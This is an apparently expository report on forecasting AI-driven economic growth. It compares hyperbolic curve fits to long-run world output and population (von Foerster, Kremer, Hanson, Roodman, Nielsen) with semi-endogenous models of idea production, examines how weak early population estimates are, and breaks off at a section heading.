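# Forecasting AI-driven economic growth: historical curve-fitting and models of mechanism

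## Two ways to forecast growth and the terms they use

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure that output as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product (GWP) for the world. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the pace of growth because it can take over work that only people could do before, including invention. Forecasters have no earlier case of such machines to study, so they use the history of growth in two ways. Some fit a curve to past output or population and extend it. Others model how labour, machines and ideas combine to produce output, then work out what follows if AI does the labour.

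The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the fact that US income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without any visible effect on the long-run rate. This is one reason for the forecast in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on a later essay by Jones. The post also allows for another reading, that the economy needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

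Over millennia, growth in gross world product (GWP) has accelerated. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Extending that pattern gives 30% annual growth within a few decades. The early figures are rough estimates, but growth rates in the series that the research group AI Impacts examined range over five orders of magnitude, so no plausible correction would make the rate constant.

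The two records do not conflict, since they measure different things. GWP growth combines the growth of income per person in the leading countries, catch-up growth in poorer ones, and population growth. But extrapolating the two records produces conflicting forecasts. At 2% a year, the average American would be a little over four times as rich in 2100 as in 2026. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in under three years. Forecasts from the long record also depend on the period chosen. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates accelerating growth from several periods of history to the date at which it would become infinite. The years 500 to 1000 give a date around 2100, while the years 1300 to 1950 give one in the late twentieth century, which has already passed. Davidson would rely on the recent record for the near future and give the long one more weight further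 out. That is sensible, but it does not explain what would make the growth rate change.

A curve fit, which economists also call a reduced-form forecast, extends a measured pattern without modelling its cause. It assumes the shape of the curve and that its parameters will hold. It needs few numbers and can use thousands of years of data, but it has no term for AI, so it cannot distinguish a future with AI from one without. A mechanism-based or structural model derives growth from stated relations between inputs, ideas and output. Economists can use it to study questions such as what would happen if machines did research, but it requires more assumptions about the form of each relation, the value of each parameter, and the future path of any input that the model leaves unexplained. Economists call such an input exogenous, and an input whose path the model does explain endogenous. Of the papers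 Davidson found that project output to 2100, most assume that technology improves at a constant exponential rate, and all take the size of the workforce from outside the model, often from United Nations projections, so their steady growth is an assumption rather than a finding. Both methods are also open to the Lucas critique, which holds that relations measured under one regime may change under the next.

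The two methods overlap. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) shows that the simplest accelerating curve is a special case of Robert Solow's standard growth model, once the model lets every input grow through reinvestment.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Something that grows exponentially grows at a fixed percentage rate, and so doubles at fixed intervals: every 35 years at 2%. In hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with the size already reached. If y is output, the usual equation is

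growth rate of y = s·y^B

where s is a constant that sets the pace and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. When y doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B. With B = 0 the size has no effect and growth is exponential.

Suppose the first doubling takes 100 years. At every point in the second doubling, the economy is twice as large as at the matching point in the first, so its growth rate is 2^B times as high and the doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. Each later doubling is shorter than the one before it by the same factor. The table gives the year in which each doubling ends.

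| Doubling | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 200 | 168 | 150 |
| 3rd | 300 | 215 | 175 |
| 4th | 400 | 247 | 187.5 |
| 5th | 500 | 269 | 193.75 |
| All later ones | never | by about 315 | by 200 |

The intervals form a geometric series whose sum is 100/(1 − 2^(−B)), which is 200 years for B = 1 and about 315 years for B = 0.55. An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into a finite time, and the end of that time is the finite-time singularity. B = 1 corresponds to the claim that growth has tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines this claim and traces it to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. B = 0.55 is the preferred estimate of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

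The same equation gives the time left before the singularity as 1/(B × the current growth rate), so an economy that grows at 1% a year with B = 0.5 has 200 years left. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. In the example with B = 1, growth rises only from about 0.5% to 1% a year over the first century, and it stays below 30% until about four years before the singularity. With B = 0.55, growth rises from about 0.6% to 0.85% a year over the first century and stays below 30% until about seven years before the singularity.

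### Inputs and bottlenecks

Structural models start from a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. The inputs are usually labour, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology, which here means know-how rather than devices. An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable in every growth model, because firms reinvest part of what they earn. Population was accumulable while more food meant more surviving children. That ended with the demographic transition, after which richer populations had fewer children.

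Technology differs from labour and capital because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A company can double a factory's output by building a second factory and hiring as many workers again, without reinventing the product. Doubling labour and capital therefore doubles output, and doubling technology as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

In Roodman's example, an economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment raises every input to two units. The doubled labour, capital and skills double output, and the doubled technology doubles it again, to four. This allows four times as much investment, so each input gains four units and reaches six, three times its previous level. Output then rises ninefold, to 36. Growing fourfold in one generation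 and ninefold in the next is faster than exponential growth. If technology had stayed at one unit while the other inputs grew, output would have gone from one to two to four, which is exponential. If labour had also stayed fixed, each extra machine would have added less output than the one before.

How much one abundant input can achieve also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If two equally important tasks each start at a level of 1 and total output is 1, making the first task ten times as plentiful raises output to about 4.3 when σ = 2, but only to about 1.8 when σ = 0.5. Increasing the first task further can raise output without limit when σ = 2, but never past 2 when σ = 0.5. When σ is below 1, the scarce task limits output, and economists call such tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*,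 gives the example of computing. A desktop machine now has 100 million times the transistors that people had in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because someone must still decide what to compute. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a task-based model to measure how much automation has contributed to past US growth. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns σ and the number of tasks that will stay scarce.

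### How models produce ideas

Technology has to come from somewhere, and most recent models use an idea production function for this:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ is the amount added per year, L is research effort and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The exponent λ, usually at most 1, accounts for duplicated research. If λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.4 times as many ideas in a year. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a fixed team of researchers would increase A by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the same team increases A by a smaller percentage each year. Growth theory that assumes β is above 0 is called semi-endogenous.

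The theory yields a formula for steady growth in three steps. Divide both sides by A, so that the left side becomes the growth rate of ideas:

Ȧ/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

A steady rate requires the right side to stay constant. If researchers increase at rate n, then L^λ grows at rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of ideas, g. The two cancel when λn = βg, hence

g = λn/β

In the simplest production function, where output per person is proportional to A, income per person grows at the same rate.

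The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r. It gives the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Jones (2021) finds that US data roughly fit λ = 1 and β = 3, if one measures A by total factor productivity (TFP), the output obtained per unit of combined capital and labour. Then r is one third, and research effort must grow by 3% a year to keep TFP growing by 1% a year. If effort stopped growing at that point, TFP growth would fall to 0.5% after about 33 years and 0.25% after 100 years, and would approach zero without reaching it.

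Steady growth in this theory depends on a growing number of researchers, and ultimately on a growing population. The formula describes a long-run state that the US has not been in. Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population, and the rest to more schooling, better use of talent and a larger share of people in research, none of which can keep rising for ever. On his account, the 2% growth trend partly reflects one-off gains.

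The B of the curve fits is easy to confuse with the β of idea production. B describes how the growth of total output responds to its own size, with every feedback included, while β describes how hard the next idea is to find when research effort stays the same. Both can be positive in the same economy, even though a positive B speeds growth up and a positive β slows it down. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a case where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so research effort rises in proportion to the efficiency of the AI software, A. The equation above then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, growth accelerates although ideas get steadily harder to find, and the exponent in the place of B is 0.3. The exponent is positive whenever r is above 1. Roodman similarly argues that, in the economy at large,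 evidence that research is yielding less does not by itself rule out faster growth, because a larger economy can pay for more research.

The papers use some letters differently from this report. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses φ for this report's β, and β for the exponent on capital. Ord uses r for the exponent on A.

### Explosive growth and infinite output

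Explosive growth means growth of GWP above 30% a year, about ten times recent rates. Davidson uses this threshold, while Erdil and Besiroglu also require GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count. The definition sets a minimum growth rate but does not specify the shape of the curve. An economy that grew at a constant 35% a year would be explosive and exponential, while the world of 5000 BCE may have been on a hyperbolic path with growth of 0.03% a year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead calls growth explosive when feedback loops in research and investment overcome the diminishing returns to ideas, whatever the growth rate at that moment.

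Accelerating growth does not always lead to a singularity. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound over time, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. In Ord's example of a Type I explosion, Ȧ = A·log(A), so A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. The power-law equations common in this field cannot produce a Type I explosion, because any acceleration in them leads to a singularity. Some of the singularities in the literature may therefore result more from the choice of equation than from anything in the economy.

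Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes output will literally become infinite, and Roodman points out that his own projection conflicts with the laws of physics. Both expect the model to fail before the singularity because something it leaves out will have begun to matter. One possible omission is the time inventions take to spread. The equations let each new idea raise output and fund further research immediately. Ord shows that if each cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time, however short, output can become enormous but cannot reach infinity at any finite date.

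## Curves fitted to long-run output and population

### World population and November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in *Science* that put world population at infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they gathered 24 estimates of population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted a hyperbolic growth equation to them. The result was

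N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where N is the number of people and T is the number of years left until the date. This corresponds to B = 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate of population rose almost exactly in proportion to population itself. The typical error was about 7%. Von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported. His argument was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature, whereas fruit flies in a bottle only compete for food.

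The group also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. But the group measured these errors against its own predicted date, so the narrowing shows that population had followed one curve until then and does not guarantee that it would continue to. The data also fixed the date less tightly than the formula suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, notes that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17.

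For about three decades, the actual population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms says this was still true in 1994, while on the figures that Roodman compiled, the formula's prediction overtook the actual population in about 1993. Population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman notes, and it fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. The formula gives 7 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was 6.1 billion, and about 25 billion for 2019, when it was 7.6 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion, against an actual population of a little over 8 billion.

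Biological limits on reproduction would eventually have kept population from following the formula. From about 1976, the formula implied that population would double in less than 25 years, and then ever faster, while the essay *1960* puts the limit at one doubling per generation, even in a Garden of Eden. The demographic transition slowed growth long before that limit mattered.

### Growth regressed on population size

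Michael Kremer's 1993 paper used a longer record, a population series that reaches back a million years. Von Foerster's group had fitted the level of population as a function of time. Kremer instead calculated the average growth rate between each pair of dates and estimated how it depended on population at the start of the interval. This method doesn't require the forecaster to choose a singularity date, uses only the change from one observation to the next, and yields a standard error. For the years up to 1960, by Roodman's account, Kremer estimated B at 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11, so a doubling of population multiplied its growth rate by about 2.3. Another of his regressions gave 1.03. Kremer tied the equation to a theory in which more people have more ideas.

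Roodman points out that Kremer's method treats errors over time gaps of different lengths as having the same distribution. Random shocks compound, because a plague in one five-year period, for example, reduces the population on which growth in the next period depends. Errors over a ten-year gap should therefore be distributed differently from errors over a five-year gap, and the gaps in Kremer's data vary widely in length. To measure the effect, Roodman simulated many histories with a known B of 0.55 and estimated B from each using both methods. Kremer's method was nearly right on average, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14, against 0.05 for Roodman's. Roodman's method was bound to do better because his own model generated the histories, so the simulation shows only the size of its advantage.

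### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the single curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. *A note on historical economic growth* calls this paper the main attempt to work out whether another, faster mode might follow. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. He first added four exponential terms together. He then preferred a version with three terms and an extra parameter for how abruptly each takes over from the one before. In the version of May 2000, that fit gives these modes:

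| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Hanson's modes had an average error of 1.7%, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the modes because they have more parameters to adjust. According to a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature except Kremer, never dealt systematically with how to measure the quality of a fit.

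Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. Each mode in the table doubled output between about 150 and 240 times as fast as its predecessor (he counts animal brain growth as the mode before hunting). Dividing 6.3 years by those ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate the starting date, he assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, which gave 1996 or 1976, both already past when he wrote. The version with four added terms gave dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 if one counts brain growth, and doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

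The forecast also changed from draft to draft. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. By May 2000 his estimate was weeks, and in the final abstract it is days, within the next century. He says the evidence "weakly suggests" this, and two or three past transitions can hardly support a stronger claim.

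Growth since then offers a partial test. In the preferred fit, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when total growth should be halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. World output grew by 2.9% in 2019, according to Roodman's figures. De Long's data include about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year for better and more varied goods, which accounts for only part of the gap.

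Roodman re-examined Hanson's growth modes in 2020. He points out that adding exponential terms implies that every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, at a size too small to notice. He also argues that Hanson's reasoning, applied repeatedly, leads to a singularity. If each new mode is 150 times as fast as the last and gives way after nine doublings, the mode with a two-week doubling time and all later modes together last a little over four months. Roodman also found that one of Hanson's replacements for De Long's early figures, half a million people about 750,000 years ago, seems to rest on an arithmetic error, since the source's own area and density imply 9.65 million.

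### Roodman's model of random growth

Roodman wanted one continuous curve that made room for events such as the fall of Rome and the Black Death. A shock to output does not simply fade in a hyperbolic process. If a plague halves the economy, it also slows later growth and may delay everything after it by centuries. An ordinary curve with errors added around it cannot represent this. Roodman therefore used a stochastic differential equation, which adds a small random shock to growth at every instant. He also hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. With Y for GWP, the equation is

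dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + v·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The term s·Y^(1+B) gives hyperbolic growth, and δ·Y is a steady proportional loss because Roodman estimates δ to be slightly below zero. dW is a random step whose variance is proportional to elapsed time, and v sets the size of the shocks. Roodman writes σ instead of v, but this report uses σ for the elasticity of substitution.

The square root is there for convenience, because it lets the substitution X = Y^(−B) turn the equation into one that the mathematician William Feller studied in 1951 and that financial economists also use. That equation has an exact formula for the probability of any later value, given an earlier one. Roodman could therefore calculate the probability of each observation given the one before, whether the gap was 5,000 years or nine, and choose the parameters that made the whole record most probable. But B now governs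 both the size of the shocks and the speed of growth, which may distort the estimate of how random history has been.

Roodman's preferred data are 35 estimates of gross world product (GWP), from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Because the oldest estimates are so uncertain, he gave them about a third of the weight of the newest. The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Starting from output in 2019, the median date of the singularity, when output becomes infinite, is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, so including randomness in the model did not soften the conclusion as Roodman had hoped.

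That number is calculated from the equation with its parameters at their best estimates, and it makes no allowance for the chance that the equation is wrong. Roodman's model also starts from the level of output in 2019 but ignores how fast output was growing. At that level, the fitted parameters imply growth of about 7.1% a year, while the actual rate was 2.9%. The median date depends on the higher rate, at which the formula 1/(B × growth rate) leaves 25 years before the singularity, and the shocks add roughly three more. Using the actual rate in the same formula moves the date to the early 2080s.

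### How the date moves

Roodman repeated the fit with other starting years, series and treatments of recent data:

| Series | Start | Data after 1950 | B | Median date (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP, preferred fit | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 (8 years) |
| GWP | 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 | 2073 (14) |
| GWP | 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 (7) |
| GWP | 1 million BCE | yearly | 0.52 | 2060 (9) |
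| Population | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.56 | 2175 (48) |
| GWP per person | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 1.70 | 2028 (5) |
| GDP per person, France | 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.95 | 2065 (43) |

Using yearly data after 1950 delays the date by about two decades. Roodman suspects that yearly figures pick up business cycles, in which slower growth tends to follow a boom, and that this biases B downwards. He says he mildly prefers the ten-year data. His argument is reasonable, but the yearly data also contain more observations from the decades when growth failed to accelerate, so the choice affects how much weight those decades get.

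The starting year affects the projected date less than it affects the model's account of the past. In the fit to all million years with yearly data, humanity had a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman writes that either our species was very lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, which he says it surely is. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because language had by then changed how ideas spread. Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the date. Cutting the earliest estimates by almost two thirds, and later ones by progressively less, moves it to 2050, and raising them in the same proportions moves it to 2043.

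For population, B is almost the same as for GWP and about half of Kremer's 1.03, yet the median date is more than a century later. Roodman presumes that the worldwide fall in fertility explains the delay. The model fits income per person badly. Income barely changed for millennia and then rose steeply, which produces a very high B. When the fitted model is run from the beginning, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE, so the date of 2028 deserves little trust despite its small standard error. Roodman uses France to represent the richest economies because its records are long and its incomes were close to the highest in both Roman and modern times. But he has only 21 observations for it, and the date is uncertain by decades.

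Extending the trend in total factor productivity, which is closer to technology than output is, can even reverse the forecast from accelerating to slowing growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare models of productivity across countries and periods and find strong evidence that it rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. In the hyperbolic equation this corresponds to B = −1, so the growth rate halves each time productivity doubles. Professional forecasts also match this additive pattern better than an exponential one. The result leaves out the growth of labour and capital, so it does not contradict a positive B for GWP over twelve thousand years.

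### Growth since 1960

All the accelerating curves fit the data since about 1960 poorly. The next table compares average GWP growth in Roodman's data with the growth rate his preferred parameters imply at the start of each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Implied growth at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
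| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Output more than quintupled between 1970 and 2019, but it was growing more slowly in 2019 than in the 1960s. A single curve fitted to the whole record implies slower growth than actually occurred in the 1960s and 1970s, and faster growth than occurred afterwards. This later gap widens as the economy gets larger, because the growth rate implied by the curve keeps rising.

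Roodman measured how unusual each period was by fitting the model only to earlier data. For 1820, he fitted it to the record up to 1700, simulated thousands of paths forward and found that actual output fell at the 95th percentile. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the earlier data by then included the start of the industrial revolution. Observations since 1960 fall at low percentiles, especially the four since 1990. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and each would be independent of the last. Instead they come in runs, and a formal test on the preferred fit rejects independence (p = 0.007). The run of high percentiles in the nineteenth century gives some support to Hanson's view that industry broke with the past, although the industrial revolution looks like a small deviation from a straight line on Roodman's logarithmic chart.

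These runs can occur even when the fit seems excellent. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE, but this is a much weaker test than predicting each observation from the previous one, because the simulated histories differ enormously. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE.

Roodman's model also forecasts a later singularity when it is fitted to more recent data. The median date is 2031 with GWP data through 2000 and 2047 with data through 2019, so the forecast singularity was only three years closer in 2019 than in 2000.

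### What a good fit shows

Roodman's statistical test decisively rejects a constant growth rate for GWP, and B is positive for every series and period he tried. The fit gives much less evidence about how larger economies came to grow faster. Before 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so most GWP growth came from population growth. For most of the period used to estimate B = 0.55, therefore, more output led to more people, which is no longer the case.

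Roodman takes the tendency to explode as a sign that the human system is unstable, and does not treat 2047 as a literal forecast. Output might rise steeply, with AI as the most plausible cause, or it might collapse. He illustrates this with a simulated economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all grow through reinvestment. If population starts at 1 and the other three at 0.03117, the economy explodes after a long period of near-stagnation. Lowering 0.03117 to 0.03107 makes the economy decay instead.

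In another run, Roodman adds natural resources, which renew slowly and which production uses up. The takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier than without them, but it exhausts the resources and output falls to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people in the simulation never change their behaviour as resources run out. The run shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting infinite output. He says it is hard to know whether the slower growth of recent decades is permanent or a pause of a century or so.

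## What the historical record can rule out

The long-run curve fits depend on figures for centuries when almost nobody counted people. No country held a modern census before the late eighteenth century, and many had none until the nineteenth or later. For earlier dates, scholars have estimated population, and then output, from much sparser evidence. If their methods tended to produce smooth growth, a curve that fits their figures closely may reflect the methods more than the history.

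### How scholars estimated early population

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry, 2023) compares the main population series. Geneticists can infer past population growth from the ages of mutations in living people, and archaeologists from the density of bones, tools and pots, but neither method yet yields reliable world totals over thousands of years. The series therefore rely on what Newberry calls educated guesswork, in which an author collects regional figures from earlier books and adjusts them by judgement.

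Most later series draw on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978 for general readers. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases. They acknowledged that there was nothing to base a figure on for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but printed earlier figures anyway. Their estimate for the world before 10,000 BCE is based partly on the population density of present-day gorillas. The table shows how four later series depend on the *Atlas*. HYDE is the History Database of the Global Environment.

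| Series | Early population | Early income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer (1993) | the *Atlas* from 10,000 BCE, and another author's figures before that | none |
| De Long (1998) | Kremer's figures | calculated from population growth |
| Maddison (2001) | mostly the *Atlas* before 1500 | assumed near subsistence before 1500 |
| HYDE 3.2 (2017) | almost identical to the *Atlas* | none |

Where these series agree about the year 1000, it is mostly because they repeat the same source. The evidence for the earliest figures is even weaker. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

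According to the Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), McEvedy and Jones sometimes estimated populations by working backwards from a country's first census, but often they copied growth rates from one place to another. They gave 35% of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. They also set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900. Rounding adds further error. Their figures for Portugal imply 39% growth in the fifteenth century, but the unrounded numbers could imply anything from 19% to 58%.

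Guinnane mainly criticises studies that compare countries. Economists have split the 12 African regions in the *Atlas* into about 50 countries, each with its region's growth rate. One well-known study found that the potato raised population in the Old World, but without these split-off African countries the estimate is no longer distinguishable from zero. Quamrul Ashraf, who co-wrote some of the criticised work, told Guinnane that Ashraf's method of splitting regions was better than a rival one, but that does not resolve the doubts about the regional figures themselves. Curve fits use world totals, so they avoid the splitting but not the copying. Copied errors add up in a world total, whereas independent errors would partly cancel.

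The errors in long-run population estimates may be large. The blog post *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (Book and Sword, 2015) notes that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty. Newberry considers HYDE the best series for the period since 5000 BCE, but finds all long-run estimates surprisingly poor.

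### How the methods smooth the curve

McEvedy and Jones defended their total for AD 1 partly because it lay closer to the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". A researcher who fits a curve to their data will partly recover that assumption. The direction of the bias is unclear, because assuming steady growth within a period pulls B towards zero, while choosing a low total for AD 1 raises B by making later growth look faster.

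Interpolation makes the historical record seem to contain more data than it does. An author with figures for two dates can fill in the dates between them by assuming steady growth. These added figures lie exactly on a curve by construction, so a regression that treats them as observations will understate the standard error.

Estimates of GWP also need a figure for income per person. If income stayed near subsistence until 1500, as Maddison assumed, early GWP is population multiplied by a constant, so fitting both series tests the same numbers twice. De Long, as Hanson (2000) describes, found a straight-line relation between population growth and income in data for roughly 1850 to 1950 and applied it to earlier dates. This method assigns people a higher income whenever the population figures show faster growth, so an error in those figures affects De Long's output series through both population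 and income.

### Garfinkel's test

In 2020 Garfinkel asked whether growth had accelerated throughout the history of farming or only around the Industrial Revolution. Data that include the last two centuries cannot easily settle this. If an economy did not grow at all until 1700 and then grew at 2% a year, a regression over the whole period would still produce a positive B, even though the growth rate had changed only once. He therefore focused on the pre-industrial figures, although they are the least reliable.

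He fitted the hyperbolic growth equation, with population P as the measure of size, to a series starting in 10,000 BCE, and repeated the fit each time he added a later figure. The estimate of B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) but excludes Kremer's B = 1.

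Because the dates are unevenly spaced, Garfinkel also tried giving longer intervals more weight. B then became significantly positive for most end dates, but mainly because of one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, B was again not significantly above zero until about the Industrial Revolution. He also found that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola with B = 1 from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. If the figure for 10,000 BCE is included, both fit about equally badly.

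Garfinkel then turned to regional archaeology. Researchers date remains such as bones and charcoal, and use the number from each period as a measure of population. Most of their graphs show a burst of growth, which they often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many of the graphs, population then levels off or declines. Growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as the standard tables imply for AD 1 to 1500, so growth in that later period may not have been unusual. Garfinkel did no statistical analysis of these data, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that they are useless for this purpose. In the essay's comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that random growth without distinct stages produces similar graphs.

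### How little the early figures constrain B

A small calculation shows why the range for B is so wide. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in AD 1 and 600 million in 1700, which is close to the standard figures. Under Garfinkel's equation, P^(−B) changes by the same amount every year. Its changes over the two periods must therefore be in the same ratio as their lengths:

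(4^(−B) − 170^(−B)) / (170^(−B) − 600^(−B)) = 10,000 / 1,700

The solution is B = 0.26. The table shows how it changes with the figure for AD 1.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1700 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 0.031% | 0.115% | 0.51 |
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.098% | 0.41 |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.074% | 0.26 |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.050% | 0.08 |
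| 340 million | 0.044% | 0.033% | −0.12 |

A factor-of-two error in this one number moves B across most of Garfinkel's interval. If the figure for 10,000 BCE could also be wrong by a factor of two, B could be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.72. Including plagues, famines and other random shocks in the calculation would widen the range further.

Forecasts depend heavily on the value of B. For an economy growing at 3% a year, the formula 1/(B × growth rate) puts the singularity 46 years away if B = 0.72 and more than 400 years away if B = 0.08.

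### Roodman's reply

David Roodman, whose own fit to GWP gave B = 0.55, commented on Garfinkel's essay that it mostly tested the wrong value, B = 1, when a singularity requires only that B exceed 0. He suggested that "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" would have been a better title. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis.

The worked example supports both. B = 1 would require a population of only about 26 million in AD 1, less than a sixth of the standard figure, so the early data count against Kremer's value. But they cannot distinguish B = 0.3 from B = 0.

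Roodman also objected that Garfinkel, unlike Kremer, had not systematically checked how well his curves fit. Garfinkel had assumed normally distributed errors. He replied that when data are this poor, a result that depends on how the errors are treated deserves little weight.

Part of the disagreement came from their different aims. Garfinkel was testing Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, in which growing populations produce more ideas. Only data from before the Industrial Revolution can test this explanation, since every theory of that event accounts for the faster growth that followed. A forecaster extending a trend has no reason to discard the modern figures.

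### Nielsen's claim that growth never took off

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, concludes from Maddison's data that there was no take-off. He argues against the economist Oded Galor, whose theory describes a long stagnation followed by a sudden escape. When B = 1, the reciprocal of output (one divided by output) falls along a straight line. Nielsen finds such a line for the world from AD 1000 to 1955, after which growth falls below the curve. If extended, the line would reach zero in 1972, where output would become infinite (a singularity). A take-off would have bent the line downwards, and he finds no bend around the Industrial Revolution.

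By "no take-off" he means that growth did not depart from the curve. Growth still accelerates on that curve, from about 0.5% a year in 1760 to 0.8% in 1840. His plots show that a smooth hyperbola can look like stagnation followed by a sudden rise, so the hockey-stick graph is not evidence of a break.

They are weaker evidence that no break occurred. Before 1500, Maddison's series has figures only for AD 1 and AD 1000, and the curve misses the AD 1 figure by 77%. Nielsen also finds that African growth switched around 1820 to a hyperbola more than four times as fast, which he attributes to colonisation. His fitted curves reach infinity in 1929 for Western Europe and 2040 for Asia. Hyperbolas with different end dates do not add up to a single hyperbola, so the straight line for the world can only be approximate. He also assumes B = 1 throughout, but a test of the rival views would have to estimate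 B.

### Continuous acceleration or a few steps

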